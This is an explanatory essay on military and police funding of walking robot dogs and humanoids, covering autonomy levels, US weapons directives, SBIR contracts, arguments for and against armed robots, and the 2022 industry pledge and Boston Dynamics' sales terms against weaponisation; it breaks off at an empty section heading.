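# Military funding and autonomy in legged and humanoid robots, and what public demonstrations leave out

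## What walking robots are, how they are controlled, and what is in dispute

A legged robot is a machine that moves on legs instead of wheels or tracks. A robot dog has four legs; the best-known models are Spot from the American company Boston Dynamics, the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics and the Go2 from the Chinese company Unitree. A humanoid has two legs and two arms and is roughly the size and shape of a person. Companies sell both kinds for inspection, logistics and research, and their customers include police forces and armies. Armed forces have paid for research on walking machines for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 the United States, China and Ukraine began paying for humanoids meant for war. People disagree about whether that spending is necessary, whether makers can sell to soldiers and police and still keep weapons off their robots, and how much of the business the public sees.

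### What legs are good for

A legged robot can climb stairs, step over rubble and move through buildings designed for people because it needs only a series of places to put its feet, not the continuous surface that wheels require. *Spring-Brake! Handed Shearing Auxetics Improve Efficiency of Hopping and Standing* (Sullivan, Good and colleagues, 2025) lists inspection, surveying, home assistance and logistics as suitable uses for such robots. According to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*, its Spot robot can handle stairs that meet US building codes, single steps of 30 centimetres and slopes of 30 degrees.

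Soldiers face a harsher version of the same problem. Scientific American's *Brawn or Brains?* recounts that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted legged machines to carry supplies through narrow mountain passes and paid for early robot dogs such as BigDog. Drones have since added another reason to want machines that can cross rough ground. Robotics 24/7's *Legged, Wheeled, and Tracked Robots Could Be on Same Power Curve* quotes Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army research laboratory, who argued that broken terrain gives infantry the best cover from unmanned aircraft, so any vehicle helping them has to cross it too.

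The argument for humanoids is that they can in principle use the door handles, tools and vehicles that people use, and fit where people fit. Jeff Linnell, whose company Formant makes software for managing robot fleets, told The Robot Report that he could see a use for bipeds in narrow spaces but wondered why a four-legged robot would not do elsewhere. Ukraine's army complains that humanoids are heavy, expensive and often topple over, according to Noone (2026) in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that he expects robot dogs at the front well before humanoids.

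### What legs cost

The plainest drawback of legs is their energy use. In *WaveForward*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sent the same Unitree Go2 twice around a 1.1-kilometre campus route, once walking normally and once rolling on small unpowered wheels attached to its feet. Walking used about 91 watt-hours of battery and rolling about 41. The route favoured wheels because it was smooth and partly downhill, and the wheels would be of little use on a staircase. But most of the ground a robot covers on the way to a staircase is fairly flat, and there walking uses roughly twice as much energy as rolling.

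Most legged robots also use power while standing still, because their motors need current to keep them upright. A parked wheeled vehicle can hold its position without using power. Sullivan and colleagues point out that electric motors waste a lot of energy as heat when they push hard and turn slowly. This matters for surveillance, which often involves standing still and watching. Boston Dynamics gives Spot a typical running time of 90 minutes and a standby time of only 180 minutes. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, Spot would cover less than nine kilometres in 90 minutes.

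Falls also damage humanoid robots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, dropped humanoid joints onto concrete from one metre. Bare joints jammed or deformed after about twenty drops, while joints with a thin layer of padding that stiffens on impact still worked after more than forty. Padding can reduce the damage, but the researchers treat falling as inevitable for a tall machine on two legs. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a humanoid researcher's look back at several projects, calls hardware reliability and availability "persistent bottlenecks" in that work.

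Prices vary enormously, and the cheap machines can do less. The table lists the makers' figures for battery life and load alongside public prices. Spot's price dates from The Robot Report's account of an early test drive. The sources give no list price for Atlas, Boston Dynamics' factory humanoid, so the table uses an estimate from *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that researches China. The G1's figures come from Unitree.

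| | Spot (robot dog) | Unitree G1 (humanoid) | Atlas (humanoid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery life | about 90 minutes | about 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Load | 14 kg | about 2 kg per arm | 50 kg, briefly |
| Price | $74,500 | from $13,500 | about €120,000 or more |

The G1 has a low price, but at 1.32 metres tall and about 35 kilograms, it is closer to a research platform than to a substitute for a worker or a soldier. MERICS estimates that the average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (€36,000 to €62,500), compared with a break-even price of about 160,000 yuan for factory work. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, told an interviewer that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people.

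### Who controls the robot

Under remote operation, a person controls the robot from a distance. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, it carries out the task with nobody watching. Most ground robots in Ukraine, which are largely tracked, are remotely operated. Noone describes operators steering them over Starlink satellite links, which are harder to jam than ordinary radio.

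*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens experiment in supervised autonomy. A Unitree G1 carried a small cube between two workstations under software control. Operators could start or stop the routine, and a light beam across the open side of the cell triggered a halt if anyone walked in. On an ordinary industrial machine, the emergency stop cuts the power and the machine comes to rest. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. To stop safely, it has to stand still and keep its balance, which requires its own software to keep working. Ding and colleagues found no established way to certify that the software will do this, and no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids exists yet. An operator's ability to step in is therefore a weaker safeguard for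 a humanoid than for a tracked vehicle.

Some robots that look autonomous fit none of these levels, because they replay movements that engineers prepared in advance. MERICS warns that the dancing and kickboxing humanoids in company videos rarely act autonomously in real time and mostly follow a script or a remote operator.

The more important distinction is between autonomy of movement and autonomy in choosing and attacking a target. The Robot Report's test drive of a Spot robot involved only the first. Two journalists near Boston used a game controller and a laptop touchpad to steer the robot through Golden Gate Park in San Francisco, more than 3,000 miles away. At a flight of steps, one of them lined Spot up and switched on its "stairs mode", and it climbed to the top, placing its feet and keeping its balance on its own. The journalists decided where it went, when it stopped and what it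 was there for, and a Formant employee walked beside it in case something went wrong.

A weapon can also attack autonomously without being able to move. One example is a gun turret bolted to a wall and set to fire at whatever its sensors classify as an intruder. So "autonomous robot dog" is close to useless as a description of a weapon, because "autonomous" may mean that the robot climbs stairs without help or that it fires without human permission.

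Legal and military definitions rest on the second kind of autonomy. The main US text is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, notes that its categories depend on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and not on how sophisticated the machine is. They come in three grades:

- A semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) explains. A guided missile that flies itself to a target someone chose belongs here.
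- With a "human on the loop", operators can monitor the weapon and halt an attack, according to the *Defense Primer* of 2024.
- An autonomous weapon, or "human out of the loop", selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has switched it on.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines the last of these in nearly the same words, although states have not agreed on a common definition.

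If jamming cuts the link to a remotely operated robot, the robot may stop or walk back to where it started, which requires only autonomy of movement. If commanders want it to carry on fighting, it needs the other kind. Noone suggests that making the machines fully autonomous might be an answer to better jamming of Starlink, and Tollast told him that he expects the Ukrainians are working hard on this and will probably manage it at scale. Movement is still an obstacle, since even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to navigate churned-up ground.

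### How military money reaches a robot maker

An army can pay a company or a university in several ways, and a payment of one kind is poor evidence of another.

A research contract or grant pays for knowledge or a test of an idea. The recipient need not make robots for sale or have a military use in mind. In one small example, the US Office of Naval Research, the civilian National Science Foundation and a private trust helped fund the Sullivan experiments, which used a one-legged hopping machine with a spring that doubles as a brake.

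Small American firms often enter military contracting through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 per cent of that money for it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, an official guide for government buyers, describes three phases. Phase I pays for a study of whether an idea could work and normally lasts up to six months. Phase II pays for a prototype for up to two years. Phase III covers products, production or further development based on the earlier work. Its money must come from outside the programme, the award has no upper limit, and the agency need not hold a new competition. A small Phase I contract can therefore lead to a large order, though it does not commit either side to one.

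The defence department accounts for about half of all spending under SBIR, the small-business research programme, and STTR, its sister programme for joint work with research institutions. Its share was nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2023, according to CSIS's *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation*. Both programmes lapsed for six months before a new law revived them on 13 April 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes a new award in that law of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award and have an equal sum in matching funds. For defence department awards, a senior official must also commit to including the technology in the department's spending plans, which ties these awards closely to a later purchase.

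A prize competition sets a task and rewards whoever does it best. According to Noone, Ukraine's military recently launched a competition for new ground robot designs, with the stated aim of automating the front line and reducing the risk to its personnel. An army can also buy finished robots. A purchase is the strongest sign that it expects to use them, although the defence department can buy equipment just to experiment with it.

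Chinese funding is harder to sort this way. MERICS describes state funds and subsidies that support robotics as an industry, alongside a national strategy of "military-civil fusion" that aims to integrate civilian and military technology. Many Chinese robot firms try to distance themselves from military work, but MERICS expects this to become harder.

### Dual use and coercive use

Technology is dual use when it serves both civilian and military purposes. Nearly everything in a legged robot is dual use, since the same software keeps it upright on a factory staircase and in a ruined house. This is an advantage for the SBIR program, which Congress set up partly to get federally funded technology into private markets. On its sales page, Unitree calls the G1 "a civilian robot" and asks buyers not to make dangerous modifications, but leaves the decision to them.

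Coercive use is a state's use of robots to control, search, detain or frighten people through its police, border or prison services. It can happen without weapons or an army, so rules about armed robots may not cover it. Whether a use is coercive depends on the task rather than the equipment. Using a robot dog to look inside an abandoned suitcase is bomb disposal, while sending the same dog through a flat to find someone hiding there is coercive. Boston Dynamics' *Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023) is a version of Spot for public agencies, and its name is broad enough to cover both uses.

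### The claims and the positions

Three claims carry most of the public argument, and each needs tightening before evidence can bear on it.

One claim is that armies fund much of this field. This could mean that walking robots would not exist in their present form without military research money, or that armies pay for much of the work now. Either could be true without the other. China built 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total by MERICS's count, and most went to training centres, laboratories, logistics firms and factories.

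Another claim is that there are few limits on what the money is for. Limits might apply to the funding, the weapon, the seller or the eventual user, and a lack of limits on one does not prove a lack of limits on the others. The 2026 *Defense Primer* states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon's directive requires reviews and realistic testing. In 2023, the head of the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General asked for specific bans and restrictions by 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they were still asking in August 2026.

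The last claim is that demonstrations leave out war and policing. A demonstration here means any public showing of a robot by its maker or a government. Boston Dynamics (2026) launched its product version of Atlas in Las Vegas as an industrial worker, sharing the stage with a troupe of dancing Spots. That fits the claim, but leaving out military or police use is misleading only if there was such a use. There are also counterexamples. Ukraine illustrated its competition with an AI-generated picture of robots firing at human-shaped targets, and the German army included a four-legged robot in a display of its strength in May 2026.

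People who argue over these claims broadly hold one of three positions. The first is that armies should pay for walking robots, because the robots can take risks that now fall on soldiers and because rival states are building them too. The second is that makers may sell to armies and police as long as the robots stay unarmed. Six companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, took roughly this position in a 2022 open letter. The third is that voluntary promises are too weak, and that states should set binding limits on arming these robots and on letting them choose human targets, and require funders, makers and users to disclose what they are doing.

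## The case for military walking robots

Few people in the business argue for arming walking robots as bluntly as Sankaet Pathak, who runs Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes a humanoid called Phantom and has research money from the US armed forces. He said in Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) that pretending nobody needs to weaponise robots "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". He told Koetsier in *Terminator?* that his robots would probably pull a trigger at some point. A person would still decide where the robot went and what it shot, while software handled the walking, which Pathak calls autonomy "on how, but not on what". According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, he expects to begin testing weapon options as early as next year.

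Pathak sells these machines, so he has a financial interest in the argument. But US Army officials, academic roboticists and Chinese military writers also accept parts of his reasoning, though they differ over how far it goes. A good reason to send a machine into a tunnel doesn't by itself justify giving it legs, arming it or letting it choose whom to shoot.

### Sparing soldiers

The most widely shared argument runs like this:

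1. Some military tasks are dangerous mainly because a person has to go first into a place nobody has seen.
2. A robot can do some of these tasks well enough.
3. Losing a robot is far less bad than losing a person.
4. So armies should send robots first, and should pay to develop the ones they lack.

Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, defends the third premise in Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War*, which carries a Reuters investigation. He says "the robot can become expendable" if losing it spares a human life. General James Rainey, then head of the US Army command that plans future forces, treated the conclusion as a duty, speaking of "the moral responsibility to not trade blood for first contact with the enemy" (Thompson, 2023, *Rainey*). According to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025), he said in March 2025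 that robots could clear a building or set off explosives to break through an obstacle, while soldiers would keep the "values-based" decisions.

Asharq Al-Awsat describes a Chinese study of the same job, in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology modelled humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles clearing a building room by room alongside troops.

None of the four steps concerns legs. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded Foundation, gives a reason for them in The Independent's *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME magazine feature. He argues that a humanoid could use the guns, grenade launchers and vehicles the US military already owns, and could enter low bunkers that drones cannot reach. Juo-Min Chou, a defence researcher in Taiwan, accepts that two hands and two feet could help in buildings, tunnels and ships, but told Reuters that robot dogs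 and wheeled or tracked machines would generally be cheaper for simple scouting and supply. Scott Patterson, a Marine veteran who now runs a laundry-robot company, told Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) that he had watched a video of Phantom loading mortar shells and saw no need for a humanoid.

The Army's own claim is modest. Its technology chief, Alex Miller, presented humanoids in September 2026 as one part of a wider push for autonomy that should give the Army a broader range of robots, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. He gave a reason to try humanoids without claiming that soldiers need them.

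Price also matters, because an army can treat a robot as expendable only if it can afford another. Rainey wanted equipment that was either "cheap and mass" or "expensive and exquisite", and didn't want most of the money spent on anything in between. Today's humanoids are in between, because they cost tens of thousands of euros even in China and they fall over. Pathak told TIME that a Phantom would probably cost less than $20,000 once Foundation had built half a million of them. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, by Pathak's account, Foundation had put about ten into use by September 2026.

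The argument that robots protect soldiers can lead to arming the robots without anyone quite deciding to. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Brigadier General Chad Chalfont proposed tasks for robots that include suppressing the enemy, which normally means shooting at them. If a robot enters a building first to protect the soldiers behind it, a commander will soon want it to shoot back.

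### The people it leaves out

A robot that goes first protects only the side that sent it. It may still face people, and the third premise includes no benefit for them. LeBlanc answers that both sides will end up with robots. He told TIME that "droid battles" would turn war into "an economic conflict", which he thinks would be for the better.

Wars end when one side's will breaks. LeBlanc argues that once humans have left the battlefield, the only way to break it will be to attack morale, as Russia has done by striking Ukraine's energy system and leaving people without heat. He considers this preferable to firebombing a population, and it probably is, but it would shift some of the suffering from soldiers to civilians.

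Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, raises a different objection: "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war." If robots reduce military deaths, governments may start more wars. Suppose, hypothetically, that a war kills 1,000 of an army's soldiers and 3,000 other people, and that robots halve the soldiers' deaths. The total falls from 4,000 to 3,500, so eight wars with robots kill as many people as seven without them. One extra war for every seven would therefore cancel the whole gain. The larger the share of deaths among people robots would not replace, the smaller the increase in wars needed to cancel the gain.

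The Independent describes how this might happen during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed US Navy ship to break the blockade would be a grave step. Sending an unmanned submersible would feel less confrontational, as would a Chinese decision to sink it. Each move might seem safe, but together they could lead towards full war.

Defenders can reasonably reply that body armour and battlefield surgery also reduce a side's casualties, and hardly anyone wants soldiers to go without them. Sinking an uncrewed vessel also leaves no dead crew to avenge, which may make a war easier to stop. But armour only lowers the risk to soldiers, while LeBlanc hopes to remove it, so the objection applies more strongly to his version than to the Army's. In Rainey's plans, robots go in ahead of soldiers who can still die, so a government considering war still has to expect deaths among its own troops.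 How strongly leaders respond to lower casualties is a question of fact, but Kavanagh and LeBlanc both answer it from judgement rather than figures.

### Restraint

Another argument is that armed robots could kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person because they are frightened, exhausted or angry. A robot has no such states and no life to protect, so it could hold its fire until the target's identity was certain, even if it was destroyed as a result.

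Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that robots, though imperfect, need not put their own survival first, can therefore act conservatively when they are unsure what they are looking at, and might in time obey the laws of war better than people do. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, made a similar point in an interview summarised in Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?* Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* reports that a US official used the argument against new international rules, saying that human judgement in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant".

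Pathak told Koetsier that if an army is trying to get one person in a building and will not risk its soldiers, its only option is to destroy the building with a bomb. Humanoids, he said, could walk in and go after only that person.

Much of this benefit does not require a machine to choose targets. A remote operator is also out of danger, and can wait and look again. But the operator can still be tired or angry, and critics say that remote warfare makes killing feel like a game. Pathak agreed, saying "for sure," when Koetsier suggested that the future of war was video games.

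Full autonomy would remove the tired operator, but the machine would then have to judge people. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons may struggle to recognise surrender, because it depends on context, conduct and intent. The Independent gives the example of a child running towards a soldier with open scissors, where any adult would see that the child is harmless. A machine that feels no fear can still misidentify what it sees, and holding fire helps only if the machine can detect its own uncertainty.

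In Ukraine in January 2026, three wounded Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot that resembled a small tank. This shows that people can surrender to a robot without being killed. But operators steer most Ukrainian ground robots remotely, so a person probably chose not to kill the soldiers.

Pathak's own reasoning raises a harder problem. Arkin's robot can wait before shooting because it has no fear, but someone still has to order it to wait. Pathak told Koetsier that if the first body into a building is "docile", the enemy will stay hidden, so the robot has to be "first body in and deadly". This reasoning doesn't depend on the robot's own safety. Commanders may want it to shoot quickly to finish the job or protect the soldiers behind it, and they will set its rules accordingly.

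The comparison with a bomb also depends on what the army would otherwise have done. If it would have bombed the building, sending robots could save everyone else inside. If it would have waited, or left the target alone because of the neighbours, the robots make possible an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Politis reports that Pathak told Euronews Next that a group of humanoids makes little sense for mass destruction because a bomb would do it more cheaply. He meant this to calm fears of killer robots, but the lower cost also gives a commander a reason to keep bombing. Semafor reports that Foundation's near-term plans are for front lines where civilians are out of reach, so the robots would have few bystanders to spare.

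Peter Asaro, a philosopher and roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would object even to a machine with a good record. Machines "are not moral or legal agents", he told TIME, and he sees the matter as one of human dignity. Supporters can answer that the dead gain nothing from having been killed by somebody who understood the act. Pathak can also answer that a human makes the choice under his arrangement. That answer holds only while the arrangement stays in place, and when Scharre was asked whether armies should commit to keeping humans in the loop, he said he did not think it "viable".

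### Rivalry

Pathak also told Koetsier that the United States should build military robots because China and Russia are pursuing them, and American restraint would not stop either country. A country without such robots, he said, would be at the mercy of those that have them. He claims that many wars would end before they began if the US military could show that it had 100,000 working robots. LeBlanc likewise expects huge robot armies to cancel each other out, as nuclear arsenals do.

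The premise about rivals is partly true. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military notices, studies and other documents and found growing research on humanoids for war, but no evidence that any operational PLA unit has an armed one. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that humanoids would "stream onto the battlefield" if costs fall and engineers solve problems of movement, perception and intelligence.

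A Chinese officer could make Pathak's argument word for word, because each army can truthfully point to the other's interest in military robots. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) describes a contest for "prototype militarized humanoids" that the US Army opened in August 2025. A year later, the PLA's official newspaper called for faster transfer of robot technology from laboratories to training grounds.

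The conclusion depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. Suppose each side's first choice is to be the only one with robot soldiers, its second is for neither to have them, its third is for both to have them, and its last is to be the only one without them. Then each side does better by building them whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is an equally good argument against giving up the robots alone and for an agreement that both sides can verify.

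Pathak rejects that ranking. He told TIME that a cold war is "genuinely a good thing" because it forces everybody to innovate, and that he wants China, America and everyone else to have humanoids. On this view, a world in which both sides have them is better than one in which neither does, so there is no reason to negotiate an agreement to give them up. Anyone who thinks the race is harmful has to reject his conclusion, even if they accept his facts.

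The argument that robots would spare soldiers' lives weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons deter because an attacker stands to lose its cities, while an attacker that sends robots stands to lose machines meant to be expendable. If they are as expendable as Hong and LeBlanc hope, the prospect of losing them will do little to deter an attack. Robots could still deter by making an attack likely to fail, as any strong army does, but this more ordinary kind of deterrence has often broken down. Pathak himself concedes that the nuclear standoff left room for proxy wars.

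The appeal to rivals is also hard to limit, because if a rival's armed robots justify arming one's own, its autonomous robots justify removing the human operator. Kavanagh calls this "a slippery slope", made worse because neither side in a conflict can see what the other has done. Drones in Ukraine already attack without a human when jamming cuts the link. Pathak's promise that people will choose the targets would face the same pressure.

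US military research can also help China directly. According to *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), Unitree based the designs of its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had paid for. Supporters of the spending may conclude that America should guard its results better and manufacture more at home, but they can hardly assume that each new research grant puts the US further ahead of China.

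### Openness

Pathak's remark about false virtue suggests one more argument, though he doesn't state its later steps. Armies and police will use capable robots for force whatever the makers say, and the public can question only what it knows about. A company that announces a military purpose and takes government contracts for it is therefore easier to hold to account than one that sells a "civilian" robot and ignores how armies and police use it.

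Foundation has been frank about its aims. Pathak discussed patrols on the US southern border with Fox News (*Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, 2026), and LeBlanc handed a shotgun to a Phantom in front of TIME's photographer. Employees also knew about the turn to defence, so they could choose to leave over it. A former employee told Focal News that at least two did.

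Companies that are open about their military purpose can still be inaccurate about their military work, which they have as much reason to exaggerate as companies selling to factories have to play down. Foundation said in February 2026 that it had sent two robots to Ukraine for testing. The journalist Craig Smith, who travelled with the team, told Focal News that they never crossed the border, and LeBlanc later wrote that he had not meant to suggest that the company gave a demonstration there. A television presenter had also credited Foundation with a $24 million Pentagon contract, but Focal News found no sign of it in federal spending records; a subsidiary held four contracts worth $3.22 million.

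Reporters caught these discrepancies because spending records were public and a witness and a Ukrainian defence organisation were willing to talk. Military funding helped only by leaving a public record. The argument therefore supports publishing contracts and trial results more than it supports signing more contracts, and it applies equally to a company that keeps its robots unarmed.

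## The case for selling robots to armies and police but keeping them unarmed

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". They promised to keep weapons off their robots but did not refuse to deal with armies or police. Boston Dynamics led the effort. The other signers were Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of robot dogs for industrial inspection; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mostly wheeled research robots; Open Robotics, which maintained a widely used set of free robot software; and Unitree.

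The open letter's signers were reacting to viral videos of legged robots with guns strapped to them. Some of those robots came from the signers, according to *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022). The signers blamed "a small number of people" for "makeshift efforts" to arm robots that anyone could buy, so the letter is much clearer about hobbyists than about governments.

### What the six companies promised

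The pledge, which Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes in full, covers "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", a phrase the signers do not define. Their reasons suggest what they meant, since they object to arming robots that are "widely available to the public" and can reach places where people live and work. Spot and the Go2 plainly fit that description. A robot dog designed as a weapon and sold only to armies might not, so a signer could perhaps build one without breaking the pledge. But the pledge also covers "the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", so a signer would break it by using its existing walking software in such a weapon. A company that already makes good walking robots would probably not want to write new software from scratch.

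The promises about customers vary in strength:

- The signers will not weaponise their robots or software, and "will not support others to do so". They attach no conditions to this.
- "When possible", they will review what customers intend to do with the robots. Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized* (2022) picked out those two words as the reason for scepticism. The qualification is partly just realistic, since a maker cannot question somebody who buys a used robot from a stranger. It also lets each company decide for itself when a review is possible.
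- They will "explore the development of technological features" that might reduce the risk. This commits them to research, and they could keep the promise without ever installing anything.

The letter's signers set up no outside check and no penalty for a company that breaks the pledge. They warned that untrustworthy people could use robots to invade civil rights or to "threaten, harm, or intimidate others", and called weapons "one area of particular concern". But every firm promise in the letter is about weapons, so the signers did not promise to prevent other misuse they worried about, such as police frightening people with an unarmed robot dog. They also said nothing about funding, so a signer can take research money from an army without breaking the pledge.

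The signers wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so they weren't calling for armies to disarm or objecting to missiles or armed drones. Their view of armed robot dogs in government hands is less clear. Military Times pointed out that Ghost Robotics, which did not sign, had shown one at a US Army trade conference a year earlier. A prototype at a trade show is hardly a technology that states already "use", but an army that later adopted such a robot could say that it counted as one. The signers' own promise not to arm their robots has no exception for government customers, so the statement about existing technologies affects what they criticise in others more than what they may do themselves.

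The vendors that signed the letter against weaponizing general-purpose robots asked lawmakers to work with them to promote safe use of the robots and "prohibit their misuse", without defining misuse or proposing a rule. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that the industry needed "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it". The company hoped wider discussion would lead to a "policy framework", according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*. A law against private citizens arming shop-bought robots would meet most of these requests without restricting armies.

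### Boston Dynamics' rules for its own customers

Boston Dynamics' sales contract already banned weapons when the company signed the letter, and it still does under Rohit Prasad, who became chief executive in October 2026 (Pearl, 2026, *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*). The contract obliges buyers to follow the company's short set of ethical principles.

In the principles, Boston Dynamics says it will not authorise or work with anyone who wants to use its robots "as weapons or autonomous targeting systems", or in ways that violate privacy and civil rights laws. It says that serving government customers who preserve safety and security fits its mission if they follow these rules.

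Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) is stricter than the letter. It prohibits intentional use of the robot as a weapon, in support of any weapon, or "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". The six signers mentioned intimidation as a misuse but made no promise about it. However, the contract prohibits only intentional intimidation. A robot dog that comes through the bedroom door will frighten most people, but the officer steering it can say that this was not the purpose.

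American police and public safety agencies must also adopt and publish a policy on Spot's use before the first robot arrives. The policy should deal with privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponisation, and staff must enrol in a training course. Boston Dynamics can therefore withhold delivery until the policy is published. But the contract lists topics without setting a minimum standard for any of them, so an agency could publish a policy that permits almost everything. The policy requirement does not apply to armies or foreign police forces. Buyers who want Spot for public safety must also prepare a communications strategy about its public use and review it with the company, but they need not publish it.

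When a reporter asked what happens if a customer breaks the rules, Boston Dynamics did not answer, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*. The contract supplies part of the answer. If a buyer uses Spot as a weapon or to intimidate someone:

- the warranty lapses;
- the software licence ends at once, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions;
- the buyer loses the usual protection against claims for indirect losses, so the company could sue for more than the direct damage.

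Disabling the robot is potentially a powerful remedy, because Spot cannot walk without its software. But Boston Dynamics has the right to do this and no duty to, and the contract does not specify how it would disable a robot that its owner keeps offline. A police force that published a good policy and then ignored it would not automatically lose its licence unless it also did something on the prohibited list, such as using the robot illegally. Boston Dynamics could, however, refuse to ship it more robots. Because the contract is between the company and the buyer, people affected by a breach depend on the company hearing about it and deciding to act.

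Boston Dynamics has a better chance of finding out whether a customer has armed a robot if it leases the robot than if it sells it. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), the company keeps ownership and can inspect the robot on ten days' written notice. "Credible information" that the customer intends to violate the law or an important term is enough to put the customer in default, and the company can then cancel the lease and repossess the robot. The sale contract gives it no right of inspection. A maker that wanted to be sure its robots stayed unarmed could lease them to armies and police instead of selling them, although the right to repossess a robot would be hard to enforce against an army.

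### Why draw the line at weapons

The signers' main reason is public trust. They want to sell robots as "co-workers in industry and companions in our homes", and they wrote that armed versions would damage trust in all of them. Playter said the public "needs to know they can trust it" before society will accept the technology. The argument is commercial as well as moral. Most people can't tell one company's robot dog from another's, so a video of another company's armed one also hurts sales of Spot, which is why Boston Dynamics wanted an industry pledge and not just its own rule.

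But unarmed robots can lose the public's trust too. In 2021 New York's police ended a $94,000 contract with Boston Dynamics early after videos showed the company's robot entering a public housing project, according to Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics promises not to make a Robocop*. Residents objected to where the police had taken the robot and what it was doing there. If the rule against weapons is meant to protect trust, it addresses only part of the problem.

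The stronger argument is that unarmed robots can save lives. Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* lists jobs that its Spot robot already does for public agencies: inspecting unexploded bombs and suspicious packages, detecting dangerous gas, searching for survivors, and checking whether a building is sound after a fire. Without the robot, a person would have to go first, which is the same reason Army officials give for military robots. None of these jobs requires a weapon. A maker that refused to sell to any army or police force would give up these benefits, some of which go to civilians.

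Much military work is ordinary labour. Asylon Robotics (2026) announced in December that it had won a US Air Force contract worth several million dollars to use Agility's Digit for aircraft inspections. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) reports that the robots will go to the Warner Robins repair depot in Georgia. 商傳媒 describes an 18-month SBIR Phase II project in which cameras and software will look for scratches and damaged rivets. Asylon hopes to cut inspection time by up to half, with one operator watching at least five robots. In fiscal 2024, 73 per cent of the Air Force's depot maintenance ran behind schedule, up from 31 per cent in 2019. Agility's president, Daniel Diez, called defence logistics a natural next step for Digit. That position is consistent with the letter his company signed, even though the depot's aircraft include F-15 fighters.

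A rule against arming robots is also easier to check than a rule about autonomy or military use. A photograph can show that a robot has a gun on its back, but not whether a person or a program approved the shot. A rule against "military" robots would be hard to apply because the same inspection robot can work at an airline and an air base. Journalists and campaigners can help enforce a rule against visible weapons, and the 2022 videos drew a response because the problem was visible.

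This advantage disappears as the rule gets broader. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether Spot's camera is helping a soldier to aim, and Boston Dynamics is inconsistent about whether it allows this. One passage of its principles rules out "autonomous targeting systems", which would leave a soldier free to study Spot's video and call in a strike. Another describes the company's terms as prohibiting "targeting" of any kind. The contract doesn't mention targeting, but it bans using the robot "to enable any weapon", which could well cover what the soldier is doing. Read literally, it might even cover inspecting a fighter jet. The company has not published an interpretation that settles which of these uses it forbids.

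### The scout and the armed team

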